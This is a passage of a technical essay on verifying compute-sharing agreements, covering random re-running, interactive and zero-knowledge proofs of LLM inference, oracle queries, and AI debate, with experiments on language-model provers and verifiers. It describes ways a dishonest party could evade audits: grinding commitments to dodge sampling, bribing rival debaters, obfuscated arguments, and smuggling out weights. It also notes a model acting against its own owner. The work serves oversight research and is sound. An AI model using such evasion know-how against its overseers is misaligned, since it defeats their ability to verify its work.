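Even a small chance of detection can deter B. In an ordinary period on the cluster, B gains 2 by breaking the agreement. Suppose A would respond to a breach by breaking the agreement for the next 100 periods. B would then lose 200 if caught, so it should expect a net loss if the chance of detection is above 1%. But when A's half is worth 500, even certain detection won't deter B unless the owners have agreed on a larger penalty.

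Deterrence also depends on A taking alarms seriously. Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch might come from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. Some rules require judgement, such as a ban on using a model for fraud, and Cankaya expects language models to help apply them. If these models wrongly raise an alarm in 0.1% of cases, 10,000 checks a day will produce about ten false alarms. B could hide a real breach among them, and A might get used to dismissing alarms. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate, but hasn't worked out a procedure.

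Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult because small differences in hardware, software or the number of requests a model handles at once can change its results slightly. Cankaya argues that B can record these details without much trouble when it runs a finished model. Training is harder to repeat because every step depends on all the previous ones. If B had to slow down its honest work to make it repeatable, its owner would have a reason to move that work to machines that nobody monitors.

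B's owner might also try to send results out without using the cables, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit such leaks to less than a few thousand bits per second, but not to stop them completely. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits per weight would take about 35 years. But the same leak could carry about 20 words of ordinary text per second, which is enough if B's owner only wants answers from a forbidden model.

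The system has two larger gaps. It covers only data centres that A knows about, so two governments would also need a way to keep track of AI chips. And it assumes that the cheater is an owner who fears being caught. A model acting against its own owner might do so within permitted work whose traffic matches every hash, and the consequences of being caught by A might not deter it.

The cluster agreement is easier to check than a treaty because it covers a known set of machines. A doesn't need to account for any computers B's owner has elsewhere. It only needs a record of everything that enters its own half, which the devices could provide if the rental company installed them on the cluster's cables. A company willing to do that could also block B's requests itself, so the owners would need the record only if they didn't trust the company to block them.

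## How does the cost of checking grow with the computation being checked?

Suppose B hands over a record of its work that is T steps long, and A wants to check it. If A repeats everything, it has to do T steps. If A repeats a fixed number of randomly chosen steps, its work doesn't grow with T, but it will probably miss a single false step. A cryptographic proof would expose that step, and A's work would grow only with the logarithm of T or not at all. But producing the proof may take B a thousand times as much work as the original computation.

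### Repeating the work

To re-run B's jobs, A needs B's program, its inputs and enough machines. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) measured how long re-running takes for a language model in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*. Llama 3 took 32.13 seconds to write an answer of 792 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To check part of the answer, they gave an identical copy of the model the question and the answer so far, and compared the tokens it wrote next with the original. Checking 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, and checking 400 took 19.85 seconds.

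A could also have its copy of the model read the finished answer and test whether the model would have chosen each token, given the ones before it. This should be cheaper, since Chong and colleagues note that commercial providers charge three to five times as much for tokens a model writes as for tokens it reads. But an answer ten times as long would still cost about ten times as much to check.

Small differences in hardware or software can prevent a computation from being repeated exactly, and some models are easier to check than others. Zhou (2026) compared nine models from seven providers in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* and found that their reproducibility varied by a factor of 5.8.

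A can save much more by re-running only k jobs, chosen at random. If a share f of B's jobs break the agreement, each check misses with probability 1 − f, so A catches at least one breach with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With f = 1%, the 300 checks mentioned earlier therefore have about a 95% chance of catching at least one breach, however many jobs B ran.

Such a sample would usually miss a single breach in the period when A's half is worth 500. If B ran a million jobs and one of them intruded on A's half, 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, A would have to re-run 950,000 of the million jobs.

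Several checkers can share the work, but this doesn't reduce the total. Suppose B has altered two of the 20 segments of an answer. By Chong and colleagues' formula, five independent checkers who each test two random segments have a 66% chance of noticing. One checker who tests ten different segments has a higher chance, 76%, because independent checkers sometimes pick the same segments as each other.

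Sampling can work even if B won't let A see its model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud provider to train a model. The provider divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network and a few training steps, and sends the customer hashes of the values at the edges of each block. The customer later picks some blocks, and a program in an attested enclave re-runs them from the stored values. Only the verdict leaves the enclave, so the customer never sees the weights. Smaller blocks take less computation to re-run, but they require the provider to hash and store more values.

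### Settling a dispute between two provers

A can avoid both re-running the whole computation and relying on sampling if a second party has also done the computation. Suppose B and the rental company each ran the same T steps and report different results. A asks both for a hash of their state at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first half. A repeats this on the half with the first disagreement until only one step is left, then runs that step itself. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds.

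*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, applies this idea to neural networks. At least one of the parties must be honest, but A doesn't need to know which. If both report the same false result, A has no dispute to settle.

### The sum-check protocol

With only one prover, A needs a procedure in which a false claim leads B to make further false claims until A can check one directly. The sum-check protocol does this for sums. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol in detail and credits it to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan (1992).

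Suppose B claims that the values of g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 1 add up to 9 over the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1. All calculations are modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The four values are 1, 1, 3 and 4, so B is right. A could easily add four numbers, but the same steps work for sums with far too many terms for A to add.

1. B adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, and sends the result, 5x + 2. A sets x to 0 and then to 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9.
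2. A picks a random number for x, say 10, and gets 5 × 10 + 2 = 52. B now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 52.
3. B sends g(10, y), which is 21 + 10y. A sets y to 0 and then to 1, gets 21 and 31, and confirms that they add up to 52.
4. A picks a random number for y, say 5, and gets 21 + 50 = 71. A then calculates g(10, 5) itself, also gets 71, and accepts.

Now suppose B claims that the sum is 10. A would reject 5x + 2 in step 1, so B has to send a different line. It could send 6x + 2, which gives 2 and 8. But two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at x = 0. If A picks 10, B's line gives 62 instead of the true 52, so B has to defend another false number.

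B could continue with the line 21 + 20y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 21 and 41, which sum to 62. This line meets the true one only at y = 0. If A picks 5, B's line gives 121, which is 24 modulo 97. A's own calculation gives 71, so A rejects. B goes undetected only if A happens to pick the meeting point in one of the two rounds, which has a probability of at most 2/97, or about 2%.

A has to keep each number secret until B has sent its line. If B knew in advance that A would pick x = 10, it could send 56x + 74. Modulo 97, that line adds up to the false 10 in step 1 and gives the true 52 in step 2, so B could answer honestly from then on and pass.

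A false claim passes with probability at most md/p, where m is the number of variables, d is the maximum degree of the polynomials and p is the prime, so a larger prime makes cheating less likely to succeed. Shu and colleagues use p = 2⁶¹ − 1, which keeps the probability below 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, even with 400 variables and degree five. A sum over m variables has 2ᵐ terms but takes only m rounds to check, so doubling the number of terms adds only one round for A.

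Sum-check could help A on the cluster. Suppose meters that both owners trust log 2²⁰ jobs (about a million), recording a 1 for each of B's jobs that ran on A's machines and a 0 for every other job. B doesn't want A to read the log, but claims that the entries add up to 0. If the jobs are numbered in binary, each of the 20 digits can be treated as a variable. Exactly one polynomial with degree at most one in each variable matches the log. The meters publish a polynomial commitment, which fixes the log as a hash commitment would, but also lets B prove the polynomial's value at any single point.

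The protocol then takes 20 rounds. If the log contains even a single 1, B's claim is false and has a probability below 10⁻¹⁷ of passing. With 300 spot checks instead, A would miss a single such entry 99.97% of the time. But the proof only covers the log, so A still has to trust that the meters recorded every job.

### From sums to whole computations

Random questions can also establish facts for which nobody knows a short written proof. Suppose B claims that two complicated network diagrams differ by more than the names of their points. A secretly picks one of them, shuffles the names and asks B which one it was. With enough computing power, B can always answer correctly if the diagrams differ in this way. If they don't, B can only guess, and its chance of 24 correct answers in a row is about one in 17 million.

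In 1992, Shamir proved IP = PSPACE, which states that A can check a claim by interactive proof in time polynomial in the claim's length exactly when a computer could settle it with memory polynomial in that length. His proof turns logical statements into arithmetic, with "for every" as a product and "there is" as a kind of sum, so that B can defend them round by round as in sum-check.

Franco and Gershenson report that deciding whether an agent with bounded context and running time could ever break the agreement is PSPACE-complete, so Shamir's theorem applies. In principle, then, B could prove to A that its program is safe. But the theorem assumes that B has unlimited computing power, and nobody knows how B could produce such a proof in a reasonable time for every program.

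In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum found a more practical method for computations that do many operations in parallel. Their method arranges the computation in layers of additions and multiplications, where each layer uses only the results of the one before. B first makes a claim about the final layer. A sum-check reduces this to a claim about the layer before it, and A and B repeat this step until they reach the input, which A knows. B's work is polynomial in the size of the original computation, so an ordinary computer can do it.

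A's work grows with the number of layers. With 100 layers of about a million operations each, B does 100 million operations, but A takes part in only about 4,000 short rounds. If every step depends on the one before, there are as many layers as steps, so checking saves A no work over running the computation itself. The layers also need a regular structure, so that A can work out how they connect without reading a description of every operation.

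Neither result depends on unproven assumptions about cryptography. A only needs random numbers that B can't predict. But thousands of rounds are impractical on a slow channel. At a tenth of a second per round, 4,000 rounds take almost seven minutes, and at 20 minutes per round they take nearly two months.

B can replace the long exchange with a short cryptographic argument. In one common design, B encodes its record as described earlier, so that one false step spoils many entries. It then hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left. To reveal an entry, B sends it with the hashes that link it to the final hash, about 30 for a billion entries and 40 for a trillion. A checks a fixed number of entries, so its work grows roughly with the logarithm of T.

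B can use a hash of its own commitment to select the entries, so A doesn't have to choose them and the whole argument fits in one message. This assumes that B can't find two inputs with the same hash, and that hash values are as unpredictable as random numbers.

In other designs, proof size and checking time stay constant however long the computation was. Many of these designs require public parameters that someone has to generate honestly, since anyone who keeps the secret values used to generate them can forge proofs.

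B needs a lot of computation to produce any of these arguments. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that it typically takes at least 1,000 times as much as the original computation, because every elementary step requires cryptographic operations.

### What it costs to prove a neural network's output

Most measurements so far concern inference, the process by which a trained network produces an answer. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. With four tokens of text, a proof took about 73 seconds on 32 processor threads. A proof for GPT-2 Medium, nearly three times as large, took about twice as long. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof of less than 4 kilobytes for each half of a layer, but projects that proving all of GPT-2 Small would take about 14 minutes.

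Anchuri and colleagues timed zkLLM, a 2024 proof system, on Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights. Producing a proof took 388.3 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds. For the 13-billion-weight version, *DiFR* (2025) reports 803 seconds to produce a proof and another 986 seconds for the commitment.

*DiFR* also repeats an estimate that a proof for a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That is probably much too high, because it assumes a separate proof for every token. One pass over the finished answer can cover all its tokens, and longer texts add fairly little proving time. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8.

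Lim and Yong (*Seal, Then Sample*, 2026) scaled to a model with 70 billion weights by proving only part of the computation. B divides the run into 163 chunks and commits to the values at every boundary between them before anyone knows which chunks it must prove. It then proves the first and last chunks, which tie the run to the question and the answer, and three others chosen at random. In the one run of this size, the proof took 1,259 seconds on a computer with two terabytes of memory.

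Random sampling is again likely to miss a rare breach. If one of the other 161 chunks is false, a random sample of three includes it with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%. It would take 160 independent audits to have a 95% chance of catching it. Even a single audit of 20 random chunks would catch it only 12% of the time.

A also has to make the random choice itself. If a hash of B's commitments determined the sample, B could keep making slight changes to a false record until the sample missed the false chunk. Lim and Yong found that each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, so B would need about a quarter of a second on average to beat an audit that catches 95% of false records. At the same speed, B would need about 450,000 years to beat a proof that it could fake with a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ per attempt.

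Most of the proving time comes from the model's weights, so B can save time by proving several answers together. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, Lim and Yong proved twelve requests together in 181.9 seconds. Twelve separate proofs would take 6.5 times as long. However, requests proved together share one random sample, so if that sample misses the false chunk, they all go undetected.

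The proofs also apply only to a modified version of the model that uses simpler arithmetic. This version's most likely next token matched the original's at roughly 85% of 334,705 test positions. To prove its real work, B would have to do that work with the modified version. Lim and Yong also used test parameters that would not be secure in real use.

The random-path test described earlier takes far less time. On Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the values of a run, while zkLLM's proof took about 67,000 times as long. B then has to open part of the record at every layer along the path, and each opening takes about 0.007 milliseconds. The main measurements, shown in the table, come from different hardware, so small differences between them mean little.

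| Model | What B proves | Time for B | Size of proof | Time for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | The whole run, with four tokens | 73 s | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | The whole run, with zkLLM | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| Llama-2-7B | One random path | 0.006 s for the commitment | 3.4 MB | 0.012 s |
| Llama-2-13B | The whole run, with zkLLM | 803 s, plus 986 s for the commitment | – | – |
| Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 chunks | 1,259 s | 4.6 MB | 46.3 s |

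The random path offers a weaker guarantee than the others. It works well if B secretly runs a different model, because the two models' internal values differ in many places. In the experiments, random paths always revealed the difference between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and several attempts to forge the internal values failed. But if B changes a single value in a layer of N values, one random path has at most a 1/N chance of passing through it, or about 0.02% for a layer of 4,096 values.

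Anchuri and colleagues don't solve the problem of protecting against every kind of cheating by a language model's operator, and leave it open. Their test suits customers who suspect that a provider routinely substitutes a cheaper model, since they have many chances to catch it. A is worried about a single breach, so the test is less useful on the cluster. The test also reveals some of the model's weights and internal values, which B's owner may want to keep secret.

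### Language models as provers

B's owner would normally use specialised software to produce these proofs. But if a negotiation involved a claim that nobody had written such software for, B would have to work out a proof itself. Shu and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can do this. They gave ten models 100 tasks, each with a true claim to prove to a verifier program. The agents could write and run code, but had only ten minutes and one attempt per task.

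Forty of the tasks required several rounds of questions and answers, and some of these used sum-check or the layered method of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most, 24 of the 40, and averaged 21 over three repeated runs. Anthropic's Claude 5 Opus completed 18, and Kimi K3 completed 3.

Sol had practical difficulties as well as mathematical ones. In 44% of its failed attempts, it made mistakes such as sending a message in the wrong format or losing track of the protocol. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, completed 9 of the 40 tasks with the standard instructions. It completed 14 when the researchers added practical advice, such as keeping a record of the verifier's messages, and 22 when they suggested a strategy for the particular claim. On 18 tasks that needed only one message, Sol succeeded 12 times when it could run code and twice when it couldn't.

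A weak prover doesn't make the verifier less reliable. In the interactive tasks, a false claim would have less than a 2⁻²³ chance of passing, or one in eight million, whichever model defended it. But an honest B may fail to prove a true claim, so A shouldn't conclude from a failed proof that the claim is false. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B's claim is false, and that an honest B would prove a true claim 60% of the time. If B succeeds, A can be almost certain that the claim is true, but if B fails, the chance that it is false rises only to about 38%.

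B would probably do better with routine claims, because Shu and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed. Developers could also train models to produce proofs. Shu and colleagues describe 2025 work by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum on self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. Knowing that a model is right 99% of the time doesn't let A identify the wrong answers, but with a self-proving model A can reject any answer that lacks a valid proof.

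A simple example is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. B answers 6 and adds that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. A confirms the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so A knows that no common divisor is larger than 6 without having to search for one.

### Choosing a method

The best method for A depends on how much harm a single breach could do and how much extra work B will accept. The table compares the methods for a computation of T steps. Remote attestation takes both sides less computation than a full proof, but A has to trust the hardware and whoever holds its signing key.

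| Method | A's cost | B's extra cost | What A has to trust or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running everything | T | Keeping the inputs | That A has the right program and can repeat the results exactly |
| Re-running k random jobs | k jobs, whatever T is | Keeping and committing to a record | The same, and that no single job is decisive |
| Dispute between two provers | About log T rounds and one step | A second party has to repeat the work | That at least one of the two is honest |
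| Shamir's interactive proof | Polynomial in the length of the claim | Possibly exponential | Only that B can't predict A's random numbers |
| Layered interactive proof | Reading the input, plus the number of layers times about log T | Polynomial in T | The same, and that the computation has regular layers |
| Short cryptographic argument | About log T, or constant | Typically 1,000 times T or more | Cryptographic assumptions and, in some designs, honest public parameters |
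| Random path through a network | Milliseconds for Llama-2-7B | Milliseconds for Llama-2-7B | That B runs a different model and doesn't alter just a few values |

For ordinary periods on the cluster, re-running a few hundred random jobs is probably enough, because B gains little from a single breach and would have to repeat it often. When A's half is worth 500, a full proof may be worth the extra computation, but only if B can produce it before the period ends.

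### What a proof establishes

A valid proof shows that a stated computation gave a stated result, but not that it was the computation A cared about. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment identifies particular weights, not the name a company sells a model under, so A needs another way to find out whether they are the right weights. They also note that a proof for the modified version of a model is no evidence that B ran the original earlier.

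A complete proof can also fail to show that the agreement's purpose was met. Suppose the agreement defines B's half as machines 1 to 150, and B proves every period that it used no others. Both halves share one network connection, and B's jobs use so much of it that A's machines spend most of their time waiting for data. B's proofs are correct, but A has lost most of the value of its half.

The owners could add a limit on network traffic, and B could prove that it stays within that limit too, but the owners would have to anticipate the problem. They could instead agree that neither side may interfere unreasonably with the other's work. That would cover problems nobody foresaw, but someone would have to judge what counts as unreasonable, and none of these methods can check that judgement.

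## Can work that rests on judgement or outside data be checked cheaply?

Work that rests on judgement or outside data can sometimes be checked with little effort. Suppose the owners ban unreasonable interference with each other's work and appoint an engineer to judge what is unreasonable. If a few false answers wouldn't change the result, A can check a report on 100,000 of B's jobs with a few hundred of the engineer's judgements. If a single false answer could change the result, A needs either answers that the engineer has signed or a rival agent that can point to the false one.

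Computer scientists call a source like the engineer an oracle. A computation can query an oracle and use the answers, but contains no rule for working them out. A database, a laboratory test or the web can also be an oracle.

### Why proofs stop at the oracle

B can prove part of its report with a succinct argument. If it writes down 100,000 answers, it can prove that 96% of them are approvals, but not that the engineer would give those answers.

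Sum-check doesn't close this gap. In the earlier example, x and y could only be 0 or 1, but A's final check could use x = 10 and y = 5 because the polynomial has a value there. If B numbers its jobs in binary, the engineer can judge any job, but no job number has 10 as a digit. The polynomial that matches the engineer's judgements does have a value at that point, but calculating it requires the engineer's judgement of every job.

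*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false once computations can consult a black box. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no method avoids this problem in general. The proof uses an oracle that gives a random answer to every question, so nobody can predict one answer from the others. For some computations of t steps, A has to ask the oracle a number of questions that grows in proportion to t. This holds even if A and B exchange many messages, and even if B can't break any cryptography.

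Suppose B's work uses a million yes-or-no answers from an oracle, and its result is whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result. A dishonest B can run the same software as an honest B but feed it one false answer. A then receives the same messages that an honest B would have sent if the oracle had given that answer. A can detect the lie only by asking the oracle that question. If A asks 1,000 of the million questions, it has a 0.1% chance of catching the lie.

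Few real tasks are this bad. A can often guess what an engineer would say, and most reports don't depend on every single answer.

### Results that survive a few wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate* calls a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For such computations, B can convince A as follows:

1. B does the work, records every question and answer, and sends A a hash commitment to the record.
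2. B proves with a succinct argument that the computation would ask exactly these questions and, given these answers, would produce the reported result.
3. A picks 2/ε entries at random and B reveals them.
4. A puts those questions to the oracle itself and rejects the report if any answer differs.

Suppose the cluster's owners want the engineer to approve at least 95% of B's 100,000 jobs. They can add a margin by requiring B to report an approval rate of at least 96%. If the true rate is below 95%, B has to falsify more than 1,000 answers, or 1% of the total, to reach 96%. With ε = 1%, A has at most a 13% chance of missing every false answer if it checks 200 jobs with the engineer, and at most a one-in-a-million chance if it checks 1,375.

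At five minutes per job, 200 judgements take the engineer about 17 hours, while all 100,000 would take about four years of full-time work.

The table shows how the effort A needs to check B's work depends on the assumptions. The length of the input is n, the number of questions in B's work is ℓ, and the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before is D. I leave out constants, logarithmic factors, and factors that depend on the length of a question or the risk of error A accepts.

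| Assumption about the work | Provers it protects against | Questions A asks | A's running time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, and no question depends on an earlier answer | All | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Robust, with d levels of questions that depend on earlier levels | All | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust | Those that can't break the cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
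| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Those that can't break the cryptography | 1 | n | About log n |

Protecting against a prover with unlimited computing power can take a lot of work. With ε = 1%, ℓ = 100,000 and D = 50, the term εℓD is 50,000, compared with 100 for 1/ε. But if no question depends on an earlier answer, this protection takes more of A's computing time and hardly any more of the engineer's time.

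A report that B never intruded on A's half isn't robust, because one answer can make it false. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against honest mistakes, but not if B chooses which answers to falsify. If B's report depends on n questions and the owners put each one to many people, B needs to falsify just over half of the answers to one question, or about 1/(2n) of all the answers. A would then need about 4n spot checks. Asking each question once would take less work.

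### Oracles with a formula, and signed answers

The last row of the table covers oracles that a low-degree polynomial can represent. Every fixed database has a matching oracle of this kind. For the earlier log of about a million jobs, the polynomial has a total degree of at most 20.

B commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and proves that its result follows from them. A then picks a random point, asks B for the value of both polynomials there, and asks the oracle one question to check that its answer matches B's. If even one of B's answers is false, the polynomials for the claimed and the true answers differ. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, no more than about 20 million for a million questions and a degree of 20. If A chooses from 2¹²⁸ points, B has less than one chance in 10³¹ of escaping detection.

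A's random point doesn't correspond to any entry in the database, so someone A trusts has to compute the polynomial's value there. The keeper of a fixed database could do this, but the engineer couldn't. Nobody could do it for the live web, because it keeps changing.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes that the oracle sign each answer together with the question. B can then prove that it holds a validly signed answer to every question it asked, and A doesn't have to consult the oracle. This works even if one answer decides the result, so it would cover the report that B never intruded. A has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret.

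But this doesn't save the engineer any work, since B needs signed judgements on all 100,000 jobs. The method suits databases and automatic meters much better than people. The proof also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. An engineer might not, so B could keep asking until it got a favourable answer. To prevent this, the engineer would have to refuse repeated questions.

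Signatures also protect B's secrets. With spot checks, A sees the jobs it asks about. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this kind of leak is unavoidable in general without signatures, even if A spends as long checking the work as the work itself took. They give the example of a company that claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test. A buyer can't have the molecule tested without a sample, and a sample reveals its structure.

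### A rival that looks for the error

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which a second AI system could look for errors in the first one's work. On the cluster, A could let a third agent, C, dispute B's report. A doesn't have to trust either B or C, as long as one of them is honest.

If C says the result is wrong, B and C can use the halving method described earlier for two provers. In this version, only B reports the state at each halfway point, and C picks the half that contains the error. The table shows how this narrows a dispute over 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) steps.

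| Rounds played | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,099,511,627,776 |
| 10 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1 |

A itself checks the last step, which may now mean asking the engineer. If B's report is true, every step is correct, so C's objection fails whichever halves C chose. If the report is false, at least one half contains an error in every round, and an honest C picks a half with an error.

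This doesn't contradict the result of Barbara and colleagues, which concerns a single prover. In the example with a million answers, A has almost no chance of finding the false one by itself, but C can tell A where it is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that honest debaters don't need much more computing power than the work itself takes, whereas the original proposal assumed they had no limit. In their main theorem for oracles with fixed answers, the work takes T steps and each question to the oracle is l bits long. The honest side needs on the order of T log T steps. A needs on the order of l log T steps and asks the oracle a fixed number of questions, however large T is. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

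The theorem allows cross-examination, in which A or a debater can question a fresh copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the debate. B then presents its whole record at once, C names the faulty step, and A checks only that step. This saves time on a slow channel, where 40 rounds at 20 minutes each would take over 13 hours. A couldn't confirm that B's owner used a fresh copy, but a hash commitment to the record would also stop B from changing its account.

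The theorem assumes that:

- B's work consists of steps that a person could check one by one, given enough time.
- The honest debater can run the whole computation and predict the oracle's answers.
- The oracle's answers are correct by definition, so a judge whom B can mislead counts as right.

### Judges who don't always agree

Engineers might disagree about the same job, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse oracles that answer partly at random. B states a probability for each judgement, for example that 75% of engineers would call a job unreasonable. C can stop the debate at any figure it thinks is wrong, and A then asks a sample of engineers.

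Tiny errors in many probabilities could add up to a wrong result, so the theorem requires that if every probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most Kδ. The number of judgements A needs grows with K² but not with the length of the work. An honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and A can raise this by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

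That fixed number of judgements can be very large. In the protocol as published, A takes 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K. Even with K = 1, this is about 20 million. A more careful analysis would probably reduce it, but A rejects B's figure if it differs from the sample by 1/600, and no small panel of engineers can measure a probability that precisely. The theorem shows that the number of judgements needn't grow with the size of the task, but it doesn't show that the number is practical.

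### When the rival doesn't help

B could pay C to keep quiet. In the period when A's half is worth 500, an undetected breach gains B 497, so C might accept a bribe unless A offers a larger reward for exposing the breach. A could also invite several rivals after B has committed to its report. B would then have to bribe all of them, since one honest rival is enough to expose the breach. If C runs the same model as B, the two might overlook the same errors or cooperate without payment.

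C also has to be capable enough to debate B. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by proving that an honest C can beat a much stronger B if C can run the whole computation. But to run a trillion steps, C needs its own cluster. Irving and colleagues also acknowledged that debate relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which may not always be true.

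The most difficult problem is an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano described such arguments in 2020. Suppose B claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. It argues that the number has no divisor up to its square root, and splits that range in half again and again. C runs a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a divisor. In each round, C has to say which half contains a divisor. If there is only one in the range, C has to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row, so it loses even though it is right. B can win this way without knowing the divisor.

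In this example, A could run the quick test itself. The danger is that C may have good reasons for doubt that A can't check. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't cover such cases, because nobody could carry out B's argument step by step. It is therefore much safer for A to rely on B's reports of jobs it actually ran than on B's argument that its program would never intrude.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. C gives a probability that each of B's smaller claims is true, instead of having to find the flaw, and B has to say which estimate is too high or too low. Suppose B divides the range into 1,000 parts. C can say that each part has a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor, which is consistent with one divisor somewhere in the range. B doesn't know where the divisor is, so it can't show that any estimate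 is wrong.

However, a dishonest C could give the same estimates if the number were prime. Each would be wrong by only 0.1 percentage points, which A would hardly notice. The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest B only if its argument is stable, meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. It is an open question how often important arguments can be put in this form.

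### Experiments with language models

A second, opposing adviser seems to help judges in practice. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises experiments in which people or language models judged an answer after hearing either one adviser or two opposing ones. Judges were more accurate with two advisers than with one when the single adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

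Other researchers train the prover and the verifier together. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), Hammond and Adam-Day trained pairs of neural networks on tasks with answers that a computer can confirm, such as telling whether two network diagrams are the same apart from their labels. They also worked out when the best strategies in this training game form a valid proof system. Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that similar training made a model's solutions easier for people to check in limited time. But training rarely reaches the game's best strategies exactly, and once A has finished training its verifier, B's owner could train B against it.

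In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used ordinary models without extra training. One model answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The system reported an answer only if the second model accepted it and the first had never changed it, and otherwise abstained.

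The researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects at expert level.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Abstained | Accuracy when it reported | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 57% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
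| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 43% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

In the last row, the answers the verifier accepted were less accurate than the others. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't judge at all. A weak A that questions a strong B about a difficult subject could make the same mistake, and it couldn't detect this from the conversation alone.

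In one comparison, asking Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and reporting only unanimous answers worked better than having Haiku question it. Sonnet abstained on 28% of questions and got 91.5% of the rest right. A stricter version of the questioning, in which Haiku had to make at least one challenge, abstained on 35% and got 89.9% of the rest right. But A couldn't rely on unanimity with a rival's agent, because a dishonest B can easily repeat the same lie eight times.

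The prover in these experiments was trying to give the right answer, so the results show how well questioning finds honest mistakes, not deception. Zhang and colleagues added two tests in which they told the prover to defend a wrong answer. The verifier rejected most of these defences, which is much weaker assurance than a proof provides.

These conversations lack the completeness and soundness of interactive proofs. A model may reject a good argument or accept a bad one, and more rounds don't reliably prevent these mistakes. For example, if Haiku doesn't know a chemical fact, it may miss the same error in every round.

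Zhang and colleagues show how to recover a guarantee when the checker makes mistakes. Someone has to establish a limit on how often a false claim can pass each check, whatever the prover says and whatever has happened so far. Suppose that limit is 50%, including the checker's own mistakes, and that a true claim passes each check 98% of the time. If A accepts only claims that pass every check, then after ten checks it accepts a false claim at most 0.1% of the time and a true one 82% of the time. After 20 checks, it accepts a false claim at most about one time in a million, but a true one only 67% of the time.

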